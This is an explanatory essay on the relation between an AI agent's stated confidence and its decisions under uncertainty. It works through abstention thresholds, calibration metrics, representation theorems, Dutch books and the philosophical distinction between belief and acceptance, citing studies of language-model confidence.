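# Separating what an AI agent reports believing from what it does under uncertainty

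## Credences, reports and actions

An observer can compare what an agent does under uncertainty with how likely it says it is to succeed. For example, a language model asked a factual question it cannot look up can answer or abstain by replying "I don't know". If asked how sure it is, it may also state a number such as 70%. Philosophers and decision theorists have long argued about how stated confidence should relate to action, mostly with human agents in mind. For AI systems the question is also practical, because developers train both the actions and the numbers, and users rely on the numbers to decide which work to check.

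An agent that sincerely states its confidence as a number is reporting a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. The encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief* also describes an all-or-nothing form of belief, in which an agent believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgment.

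An agent's reported credence is the probability it states, which may differ from its actual credence. A person can lie about how confident they are, or misjudge it. A language model may produce the stated number by a different process from the one that determines its answer. For a model, "credence" means whatever internal state guides its choices as a probability would, if it has one.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it may face. "Answer everything" is a policy, and so is "answer when credence is at least one half".

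### When to answer

The standard account of how credences and acts fit together is expected utility theory. An act's expected utility, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The theory recommends the act for which this sum is highest.

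To apply it to the choice between answering and abstaining, one needs payoffs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where λ is a penalty of zero or more. Let c be the agent's credence that its answer is correct. Then

EU(answer) = c · 1 + (1 − c) · (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

and EU(abstain) = 0. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when c(1 + λ) ≥ λ, that is, when

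c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose the credence is 0.7. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and answering has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent should answer. With λ = 9, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the expected value of answering falls to 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so the agent should abstain. An honest agent would report its credence as 0.7 in both cases.

The same choice appears in other papers on different scales. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mostly don't penalize errors and instead give partial credit t for abstaining, with t = λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 corresponds to 90% credit for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a mistake and 0 for abstaining, which makes the threshold τ itself. These are the same decision problem in different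 units, because multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them never changes which act is best.

When λ = 0, a right answer earns a point and any other response earns nothing, as in ordinary exam marking. The threshold is then 0, so an agent should offer its best guess even if its credence in that guess is only 0.01. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models guess. Guessing under such scoring does not in itself make an agent overconfident, though reporting a credence of 0.9 in that guess would.

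Outside question answering, too, the same credence can justify different actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in the dry. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order and expect rain with probability 0.6, but should now leave the umbrella, because doing so has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. For AI agents that use tools, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), also considers whether an error can be undone. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse and sending an email to the wrong person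 may not be, so the same risk of error can justify going ahead in the first case and stopping in the second.

Under ordinary decision theory, an agent can therefore commit to a course of action without being confident in the belief behind it. A programmer hunting a bug may have a credence of 0.3 in the most likely cause and 0.1 in each of several others. Spending the whole afternoon on the most likely cause can be the right policy, but it gives the programmer no reason to report a credence above 0.3 to a colleague.

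### Three senses of separation

An action-report mismatch is an action that the agent's reported credence and the stated payoffs cannot jointly justify. For example, if an agent reports a credence of 0.7 but still answers at λ = 9, its expected loss under that credence is 2 points.

Wang and colleagues measure such mismatches in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that agree with the threshold rule when it is applied to the model's stated confidence. Regret is the expected utility that a decision loses, calculated from the same stated confidence. For a decision on the wrong side of the threshold, regret equals (1 + λ) · |c − λ/(1 + λ)|, which in the example is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Dividing regret by 1 + λ gives the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold, here 0.2, which can be compared across penalties of very different sizes.

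When an agent's report and action don't match, the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell us why. The agent's credence might be 0.95, in which case its answer was sensible and its report was too low. Wang and colleagues concede that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than its stated one does. The agent might also have ignored the penalty, or it might care about something that the stated payoffs leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is very confident of a claim but rightly turns down a cheap bet on it because she loathes the anxiety of betting. Someone who considered only the money would mistake her refusal for doubt.

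An agent's decisions can also be inconsistent with one another, and an observer can detect this without asking the agent what it believes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calls a policy threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when the agent's own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold. An observer can't see that probability directly. But if stating a threshold does not change the agent's beliefs, raising it can only remove answers, so a compliant agent that declines a question at 0.5 must also decline it at 0.9. Moon asked small open models the same questions at several thresholds, and a model's decisions violated this condition on up to 40% of the questions. The condition is necessary for compliance but not sufficient, since an agent that always abstains satisfies it.

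"Separating report from action" can also refer to two other arrangements, neither of which implies a mismatch. One is separate output, where the agent produces the report apart from the answer, for instance in a second message. Moon elicits stated confidence this way. Separate output changes only where the number appears. A model may state its confidence in a separate message and still have learned, from the same training that shaped its answers, that high numbers are well received.

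The other is separate reward, where the report earns its own reward, which does not affect the reward for the action. A trainer might give one point for a correct answer and separately score the stated probability by how close it was to what happened. If the trainer adds the two into a single total, the agent can give up some of one to gain more of the other, and the rewards are no longer separate in this sense.

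An agent whose reports are produced and rewarded separately from its actions may still follow the threshold rule exactly, with no mismatch between the two, while a model that gives its answer and its confidence in one sentence, under one reward, may show mismatches constantly. So evidence that separate rewards make reports more accurate does not show that a good agent's actions should ever depart from its reports. A high rate of mismatch is not evidence in favour of separation either, since it may be a defect.

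### Measuring reported confidence

Verbal confidence is a language model's stated probability that its own answer or attempt is correct. These probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the model is correct, so 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. The model is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than the observed frequencies.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 0.9 confidence on five and gets four right, and it states 0.6 on the other five and gets two right. It is overconfident by 0.1 on the first group and by 0.2 on the second.

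Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighting each group by its size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and here it is 0.225. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, and chance level is 0.5. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

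In the table, the ten answers stay fixed and only the reports change. The last column gives the points the threshold rule would earn with λ = 1 if it used those reports.

| Confidence stated on the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Points at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 | 2 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 3 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 2 |

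Lowering the reports to 0.8 and 0.4 removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. It also improves the decisions, because the rule now calls for abstaining on the weaker group. Reporting 0.6 for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, since six answers in ten are right, but it doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues stress that calibration does not require a report to be informative. The Brier score penalises both miscalibrated and uninformative reports. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent maximises its expected reward under it by reporting its actual credence.

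ECE depends on how one sorts the answers into groups, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which of two methods looks better. Ten answers would be far too few in practice.

### How a language model comes by its confidence

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage tends to produce a weak form of calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could reduce its training loss by rescaling them.

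Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the result, or a second model trained to imitate human preferences. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that earned more than expected more probable and outputs that earned less than expected less probable. If the grader rewards only correct answers, the penalty λ is 0 and the model learns to guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a penalty in some of its training, but cautions that this supplies an incentive and does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. The same parameters also normally produce both the answer and the report, so training one may change the other even when their rewards are separate.

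One of the two main ways researchers read a model's confidence is from token probabilities. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This is mainly the probability that the model will produce those words, which is not the same as the probability that they are true. It falls as answers get longer, and it splits confidence in a single answer across different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A common remedy, known as P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the reply "True". Moon uses a version with two lettered options, averages over both orders, and treats the result as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on questions with known answers.

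The other way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, which works even on commercial systems that return only text. Wang and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which, for models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than raw token probabilities. But training can shape a stated number as it can any other output. Lin and colleagues report that models favour high, round figures, and that these may be calibrated across many answers without reliably representing the model's internal state on any particular one.

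An auditor can also watch how a model's behavior changes with the penalty for errors, instead of asking it for a confidence number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls a model behaviorally calibrated if it gives the most useful response in which its confidence is at least the stated threshold. An auditor can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

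On one philosophical view, such choices determine an agent's credences, so the two can hardly differ. Other philosophers hold that an agent can act on a claim it accepts without believing it, or that its credence can stay a range of probabilities while it uses a separate rule to choose an act. Cases where fair betting odds seem to differ from credences, and schemes that pay for honest forecasts, test all of these views.

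## The view that an agent's choices fix its credences

Suppose a traveller says she is 90% sure that her train will be on time, but will pay no more than 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. If she wants the money and has no other reason to take or refuse the bet, most people would doubt that she is really 90% sure. Some philosophers and statisticians go further and hold that an agent's credence just is the number implied by its choices under risk. On this view the traveller's credence is 0.4, and her report is either insincere or a mistake about her own mind. The view allows one credence to justify different actions when the payoffs differ, as with the walker and the umbrella, but it implies that a sincere agent that knows its own mind could not show an action-report mismatch.

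The philosopher Frank Ramsey developed the idea in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes his starting point, that telling people how strongly they ought to believe something is of little use unless we know what believing it that strongly means. He proposed to measure a belief by how far the believer is prepared to act on it. He rejected feelings of conviction as a measure because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of.

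Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, puts this as a formula. Let β be a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise, and let U be the agent's utility function. Then

P(p) = (U(β) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

Suppose a bet pays a dollar if p is true and nothing otherwise. If the bet's value to the agent is two thirds of the way from the value of nothing to the value of a sure dollar, the agent's credence in p is 2/3.

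The formula would be circular if one had to know the agent's credences before measuring its utilities. Ramsey avoided this by first finding a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, and that it is equally willing to bet on or against for the same prize. Such a proposition works like a fair coin. If the agent is indifferent between an orange for certain and a toss that decides between an apple and a pear, the orange's utility is halfway between those of the other two. Repeating the procedure builds a utility scale.

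According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti in 1937 simply identified an agent's credence with the betting quotient at which the agent would take either side of a bet. A betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by the amount it pays if won.

### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's credences and utilities together from its choices. His result is a representation theorem. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives the general form of such theorems. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

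For Savage, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, means getting wet if it rains and walking unencumbered if it stays dry. His conditions require that the agent can rank any two acts, that its rankings are transitive, and that its preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their consequences differ. Several other conditions are more technical.

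The probabilities come from choices about where to stake a prize. If an agent would rather win the prize if it rains than if the home team wins, it counts rain as more probable. To turn this ranking into numbers, we can use a lottery with 100 tickets where the agent doesn't mind which ticket carries the prize. If it would rather stake the prize on rain than on 33 of the tickets, but prefers 34 tickets to rain, its credence in rain lies between 0.33 and 0.34. A lottery with more tickets would narrow the range.

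To reach a single number, Savage had to assume that the agent can make such comparisons arbitrarily fine. He also assumed that it has preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, however bizarre. Elliott notes that critics regard conditions like these as the least plausible part of any representation theorem. If an agent did meet them, a long enough series of choices could reveal everything that a report of its credence would.

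### Dutch books

The best-known argument that the credences inferred from an agent's bets should follow the rules of probability uses a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are the only candidates in an election. An agent has a credence of 0.4 that Ana will win, 0.3 that Ben will, and 0.8 that one of the two will. The last figure should be 0.7, the sum of the first two. If the agent treats its credences as prices, it will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Ana or Ben wins. It will also sell a $1 ticket on Ana for 40 cents and one on Ben for 30 cents. Each trade has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences. But it has paid 80 cents and received 70, and the ticket payouts cancel out, so it loses 10 cents whoever wins.

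| Winner | Agent collects | Agent pays out | Final result, with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Ben | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Carla | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

Any set of betting prices that breaks the rules of probability is open to a book of this kind. Hájek stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument also needs the converse, that prices that obey the rules are not open to one. Without the converse, an agent might have nothing to gain by obeying the rules. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved it in 1955.

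A Dutch book argument can't show that an agent's credences must match its betting prices, because it assumes that they do, as Hájek's statement of its first premise makes clear. For the dispute about separation, this difficulty matters more than the usual complaint that an incoherent agent can protect itself by declining to bet. If the traveller prices a punctual train at 0.4 and a late one at 0.6, her prices are coherent, and telling people that her credence in a punctual train is 0.9 doesn't let anyone exploit her. A bookie could exploit her only if she also treated her report as a price, by selling her the bet for 90 cents, buying it back for 40 and keeping the difference.

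Sometimes an agent even has reason to name a price that differs from its credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who must post odds on a claim that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Suppose her credence in it is 0.6, and an opponent who already knows the answer will choose which side of a $1 bet to take. If she posts a price of q, she loses 1 − q when the claim is true and q when it is false. Her expected loss is

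0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

which is 48 cents if she posts 0.6 and only 40 cents if she posts 1. She should post 1, although her evidence doesn't justify certainty. A defender of the view can reply that the opponent's knowledge is part of the decision problem. Anyone who takes it into account will infer from her price of 1 only that her credence is above one half. That seems right, but it means that reading a credence from a choice requires knowing how the agent understood the whole situation.

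### Interpretationism

Interpretationists consider everything a system does, not only its bets. On their view, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behavior. Elliott describes two versions of this view. Patrick Maher (1993) treated credences and utilities as a device for interpreting a person's preferences, and held that an attribution is correct if it makes better sense of those preferences than any rival does. In David Lewis's 1974 version, an interpreter should attribute attitudes that make the person's choices rational and that would be reasonable for someone with that person's evidence and history.

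Lewis later added that the attributed credences must fit how a person's choices would change in response to new evidence. He also came to think that the interpretation of a mental state depends on its role in typical members of a kind, so an unusual individual could have beliefs that fit its own behavior badly.

Stating "90%" is also an act, so an interpreter has to explain the traveller's report as well as her bet. Her credence might be 0.4 and she wanted to reassure the friend who is meeting her, or it might be 0.9 and she dislikes gambling. The better hypothesis is the one that fits the rest of her conduct, such as whether she books a tight connection. Interpretationism therefore doesn't imply that the report is wrong whenever it conflicts with a choice.

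### Different credences behind the same choices

Choices don't fix credences uniquely unless one already knows what the agent values. Suppose an ice-cream seller earns little when it rains, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. His credence in rain tomorrow is 1/3. For a bet that costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains, his expected utility is

(1/3) · 2 · (1 − x) + (2/3) · 1 · (−x) = 2/3 − (4/3)x

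This is zero at x = 1/2, so he will pay up to 50 cents, and a customer whose credence in rain is 1/2 and who values a dollar equally in all weathers will do the same. The two will agree about every bet on the weather, because each choice depends on the credence in each state multiplied by the value of a dollar in that state. These products are 2/3 in rain and 2/3 in the dry for the seller, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the customer, and only their ratio affects the choice. In general, someone with credence p in rain, for whom a dollar is worth k times as much in rain as in the dry, has a fair price of kp/(kp + 1 − p), so a credence of 0.1 and a k of 9 also give a price of 50 cents.

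The seller's preferences can satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Savage's theorem would then assign him a credence of 1/2, because it represents each consequence as having the same utility in every state. Meacham and Weisberg point out that standard representation theorems all share this limitation.

If choices fix credences in Savage's way, the seller is wrong about his own credence when he reports 1/3. Yet it may well rain on a third of the days for which he reports 1/3. If so, those reports are perfectly calibrated, and someone planning a picnic would do better to rely on them than on the probabilities implied by his bets.

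Savage's defenders could say that treating utilities as constant is only a convention, but then the number it produces can't be used to correct the seller's report. They could instead test him with prizes whose value to him doesn't depend on the weather. This would work, but choosing those prizes requires knowing what he cares about, which his weather bets can't reveal. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, similarly concludes that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

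The same problem arises when a language model chooses to answer a question for which a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer gains one. If the model weighs the penalty as stated and follows the threshold rule, its credence is at least 0.9. If training has led it to act as though a wrong answer loses only one point, its credence could be as low as 0.5.

Meacham and Weisberg raise another problem that remains even when the utilities are known. Take an agent's credences and replace each p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A credence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.75 becomes 2, and 0.9 becomes 8. The new numbers break the rules of probability but keep the same order, and an agent whose decision rule converted them back would make the same choices. The philosopher Lyle Zynda accepts that only the order of an agent's credences is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that it would then make no sense to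 say that someone finds rain much more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. A report of 0.7 would also not correspond to any quantity inside the agent, though one could still compare a series of such reports with what happened.

### Credences without preferences

In "What are degrees of belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who is confident that Mount Everest stands across the valley from him and that K2 does not. But he is indifferent among all things, so his bets would not reveal that confidence. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, any account that defines credences in terms of preferences is false.

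Elliott thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone could be as detached as the monk, because even ordinary preferences can fit more than one set of credences. He accepts that the monk example refutes the view that equates credences with an agent's actual preferences, but denies that Ramsey or Savage held it. Ramsey treated a credence as a cause of choices. Savage described an idealised rational person and allowed that people who fall short of the ideal still have credences.

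Elliott's own answer is to look at the choices an agent would make if its desires were different. Suppose one monk has a credence of 0.8 in p and another has a credence of 0.3. Neither prefers anything to anything else, so we can't tell them apart by their choices. But suppose both had desires that gave a dollar a utility of 1, a cup of tea 0.8 and getting nothing 0. The first monk would be indifferent between the tea and a bet that pays a dollar if p, while the second would take the tea. Their credences would therefore lead them to choose differently if they had these desires, even if they never actually make those choices.

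Moon's test does something similar with a language model's thresholds. Both approaches assume that an agent's credences stay the same while its payoffs or desires change.

Elliott's answer deals with the monk better than with the ice-cream seller. If there is no limit on how a dollar's value can vary with the weather, then any choices explained by a credence of 1/3 in rain and one set of desires can also be explained by a credence of 1/2 and a different set. Considering all possible desires would therefore not distinguish the two credences.

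### From representation to belief

Meacham and Weisberg's main objection is that a theorem about how one can represent an agent doesn't describe the agent's mind. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow, though he no longer has them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise holds that such theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct must be the agent's degrees of belief.

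A defender can reply that this Holmes is impossible, because credences and utilities must be connected to preferences. Meacham and Weisberg ask what kind of claim that is. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against its usual form. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have also documented that people systematically violate the preference conditions themselves.

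If the connection is instead true by definition, we can no longer use the theory to criticise an agent's choices, because every agent that has credences in the defined sense automatically maximises expected utility. For an AI agent with known utilities, no answer could be too risky given its credence, since answering would determine what that credence was. A developer therefore could not ask whether a model takes risks that its own beliefs don't support.

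The philosopher David Christensen keeps part of the view by treating the link between credences and choices as a norm. An agent with a higher credence in B than in A *ought* to prefer staking a desirable prize on B, though an irrational agent might not. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm constrains only the order of credences, so the rescaled numbers above satisfy it too. They are right that it can't yield the full rules of probability, but the norm does rule out some clear mismatches, such as when an agent sincerely reports more confidence in A than in B but always stakes its prizes on B.

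A more modest position treats betting odds as evidence of credence. Elliott takes the link between belief and preference to be central to what a credence is and uniquely important for measuring it, but allows that there may be more to a credence. Ramsey, too, called his psychological theory only a useful approximation to the truth. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the psychological reading and took probabilities to express a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

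The odds an agent accepts are good evidence of its credences when the observer knows the payoffs, the agent cares about them, and the bet changes nothing else. In one of Hájek's cases, someone a dollar short of the bus fare home accepts terrible odds for a chance to win the dollar, so the odds are poor evidence of that person's credence. Philosophers also dispute what odds show about credence in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a person may face the same bet more than once without remembering it.

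This modest position seems to me the one that survives the objections.

On this view, a sincere report and a bet are both evidence about the same credence. Neither automatically overrides the other, and an observer has to consider what else could have shaped each of them.

### Dutch books against language models

De Finetti's theorem also lets researchers check a language model's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treated models' stated probabilities as prices and computed the largest profit a bookie could guarantee per dollar staked.

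In one experiment, 15 models received the last 60 daily returns of unnamed stocks, with the next day's possible return divided into four ranges. The ranges and their combinations produce 14 events, and each model gave a probability for every event in a separate session. In one especially incoherent case, the stated probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, while the probability for the two combined was 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. A bookie who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells a third of a unit of the combined bet makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 is the smallest change that makes the forecasts add up, and its size matches the bookie's profit per dollar.

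The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be certain of something false.

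Further tests showed how much GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depends on how it is asked. Incoherence rose when the person requesting the forecast mentioned having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%, and rose most when they mentioned a gut feeling of 70% or said they felt optimistic. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical across five repetitions. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost vanished. The model can evidently produce a coherent set of probabilities, but its answers to separate queries don't reliably come from such a set. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

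The models never placed a bet, so the study compares their reports only with one another and doesn't show whether they act on any of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a test of choices, based on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. A model would repeatedly divide a budget among securities that each pay out in a single state of the world, while the prices changed. It passes if and only if all its choices could be explained by one set of probabilities and one utility function in which an extra dollar never adds more utility than the dollar before it. Andrews found no study that had run such a test on a language model. Because this test compares choices only with other choices, a model could pass both it and the test of reports while stating a probability of 0.9 and betting as if it were 0.4. Detecting that mismatch requires comparing a model's stated confidence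 with its own decisions, as Wang and colleagues do.

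## The view that one can act on what one accepts without believing it

If an agent's choices are only evidence of its credences, the agent might sometimes act on a claim that it doesn't believe. Philosophers have disagreed about whether this is possible since ancient critics of the sceptics argued that people without beliefs could not act. In recent decades, several philosophers have defended the possibility by distinguishing belief from acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for the purposes of a decision.

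### Sceptics and the charge of inaction

Sextus Empiricus was a Pyrrhonian sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), such a sceptic is skilled at opposing every argument with an equally convincing one. This leads to suspension of judgment, in which the sceptic has considered a question but neither believes nor disbelieves any answer to it. Lacking an opinion isn't enough. In the encyclopedia's example, President Obama has no belief about whether the author's mother is called Judith, but he hasn't suspended judgment about it, because he has never thought about it.

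Critics of scepticism objected that someone who suspended judgment about everything would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, such as eating bread instead of gravel. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus replies that sceptics can't be completely inactive, so they live by appearances. He grants that honey appears sweet, but suspends judgment about whether it is sweet in its own nature. Four things guide a sceptic's conduct: natural perception and thought, bodily needs such as hunger, the laws and customs of the community, and training in a craft. A sceptic can therefore eat when hungry, observe religious customs and practise medicine without asserting any theory about food, gods or disease.

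This answers the charge, but it means accepting that a sceptic who acts assents to something. Sextus says that assent to appearances is involuntary, and that a sceptic who feels hot would not claim to believe that he doesn't. Interpreters disagree about whether the sceptic has any beliefs. If assent to appearances is a kind of belief, the sceptic has given up only beliefs about philosophical and scientific matters, and an ordinary belief explains why he eats. If it isn't, the sceptic does act without belief, but does not choose which appearances to act on.

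Schwitzgebel, in *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief?*, takes a position between these two. On his account, believing that a runaway carriage is coming includes both a disposition to leap out of the way and a disposition to judge consciously that it is coming. A sceptic will leap but may lack the disposition to make that judgement. In that case, Schwitzgebel suggests, it is not quite right to say either that the sceptic believes the carriage is coming or that the sceptic doesn't.

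Appearances and customs are also little help with unfamiliar choices. A physician who must choose between two untried drugs for a new disease has no custom to follow, and if she finds the arguments for each equally convincing, neither will appear better. Under expected utility theory, she should still prefer the drug whose failure would do less harm. To apply the theory she needs credences, but she doesn't need to believe outright that either drug works.

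*Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)* (Gao, 2016) gives a modern version of the case. A sceptic persuades a friend that she can't rule out being a brain in a vat. The friend sincerely suspends judgment about whether she is holding a cup of coffee, but drinks from it anyway. Gao thinks this can be perfectly rational, but admits that the friend may still believe, with another part of her mind, that she is holding the cup. The case for action without belief is clearer when an agent chooses what to take for granted and can say why.

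### Acceptance in Cohen and Bratman

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in "Belief and Acceptance" (1989). Gao quotes his view that to accept a proposition is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in appropriate circumstances. A person can do this whether they believe the proposition, disbelieve it or have no opinion about it. In "Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context" (1992), Bratman similarly argued that beliefs are not the only attitudes that guide our practical reasoning. He denied that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence.

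On this view, people can choose what they accept but not what they believe. Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance without Belief*, points out that if someone offers him a thousand dollars to raise his arm, he can raise it, but he can't simply decide what to believe. Reasonable belief also depends on evidence, whereas it can be reasonable to accept something because doing so is safe, convenient or loyal. Finally, a belief stays the same from one context to another, while an acceptance may last only as long as a particular task. In an example that Gao adapts from Bratman, a visitor to Rome has no belief about whether a June day will be dry. She assumes it will be, because this simplifies her plans, and leaves her umbrella at the hotel. She wouldn't assume this if she were working out odds for a bet on the weather.

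Another of Bratman's cases concerns a building project. The owner can do all the work at once or split it into two stages, and each contractor can give only a range of possible costs. Suppose the figures are these:

| Contractor | Lowest cost | Middle of range | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | $20,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Plumber | $10,000 | $13,000 | $16,000 |
| Electrician | $8,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 |
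| Total | $38,000 | $49,000 | $60,000 |

The owner has $55,000. To be safe, he takes for granted that every contractor will charge the highest amount, so he splits the project. But if someone offered a prize for the closest guess at the total, he would guess about $49,000. If he gives each contractor a one-in-ten chance of charging close to the top of the range, and treats their costs as independent, his credence that all three will do so is 0.001. It is neither irrational nor dishonest for him to plan on a premise that he thinks is almost certainly false.

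*An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (Flamini, 2024) adapts Cohen's example of a lawyer. Jana is defending Tex against the charge that he killed Carson, and has no opinion about whether he did. To prepare the best defence, she takes his innocence as a premise. She might then look for other explanations of the evidence against him and for witnesses who saw him elsewhere. The prosecutors can likewise take his guilt as a premise without being fully convinced of it. If a colleague asks Jana in private how likely Tex is to be innocent, she can sincerely say 0.5, even though her work for the defence looks like that of someone much more confident of his innocence.

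Jana can't rely on the premise that Tex is innocent for every decision in the case, however. If the prosecutors offer him a plea bargain, she must advise him using her real estimate of how likely a jury is to convict. If she reasoned instead that he is innocent and that juries acquit innocent people, he might reject the offer and spend years longer in prison. To accept a premise safely, then, an agent must be able to tell which decisions to use it for, and that depends on what the agent believes.

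### Theoretical and practical credences

Even someone who chooses by expected utility takes some things for granted. The walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella considered only rain and dry weather. He took for granted that the umbrella wouldn't turn inside out, though he could hardly have been as certain of that as of a simple truth of logic.

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood concludes that an adequate model of any finite rational agent needs two sets of credences. Theoretical credences reflect how strongly the agent's reasons support each proposition, while the agent uses practical credences to make decisions. The walker might have a theoretical credence of 0.99 that the umbrella will hold and a practical credence of 1. Wedgwood defines outright belief in a proposition as a stable disposition to give it a practical credence of 1 for all normal practical purposes.

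The qualification about normal purposes matters when errors are very costly. Suppose an agent has a theoretical credence of 0.99 in its answer to a question, and a right answer earns one point. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold for answering is 0.9, so treating the answer as certain does no harm. If a wrong answer loses 999 points, the threshold is 0.999. An agent that still treated its answer as certain would expect to gain a point by answering, but by its theoretical credence the expected result is

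0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 999 = −9

and it should abstain. An agent with two sets of credences therefore needs some way of noticing when the stakes are too high for its usual simplifications.

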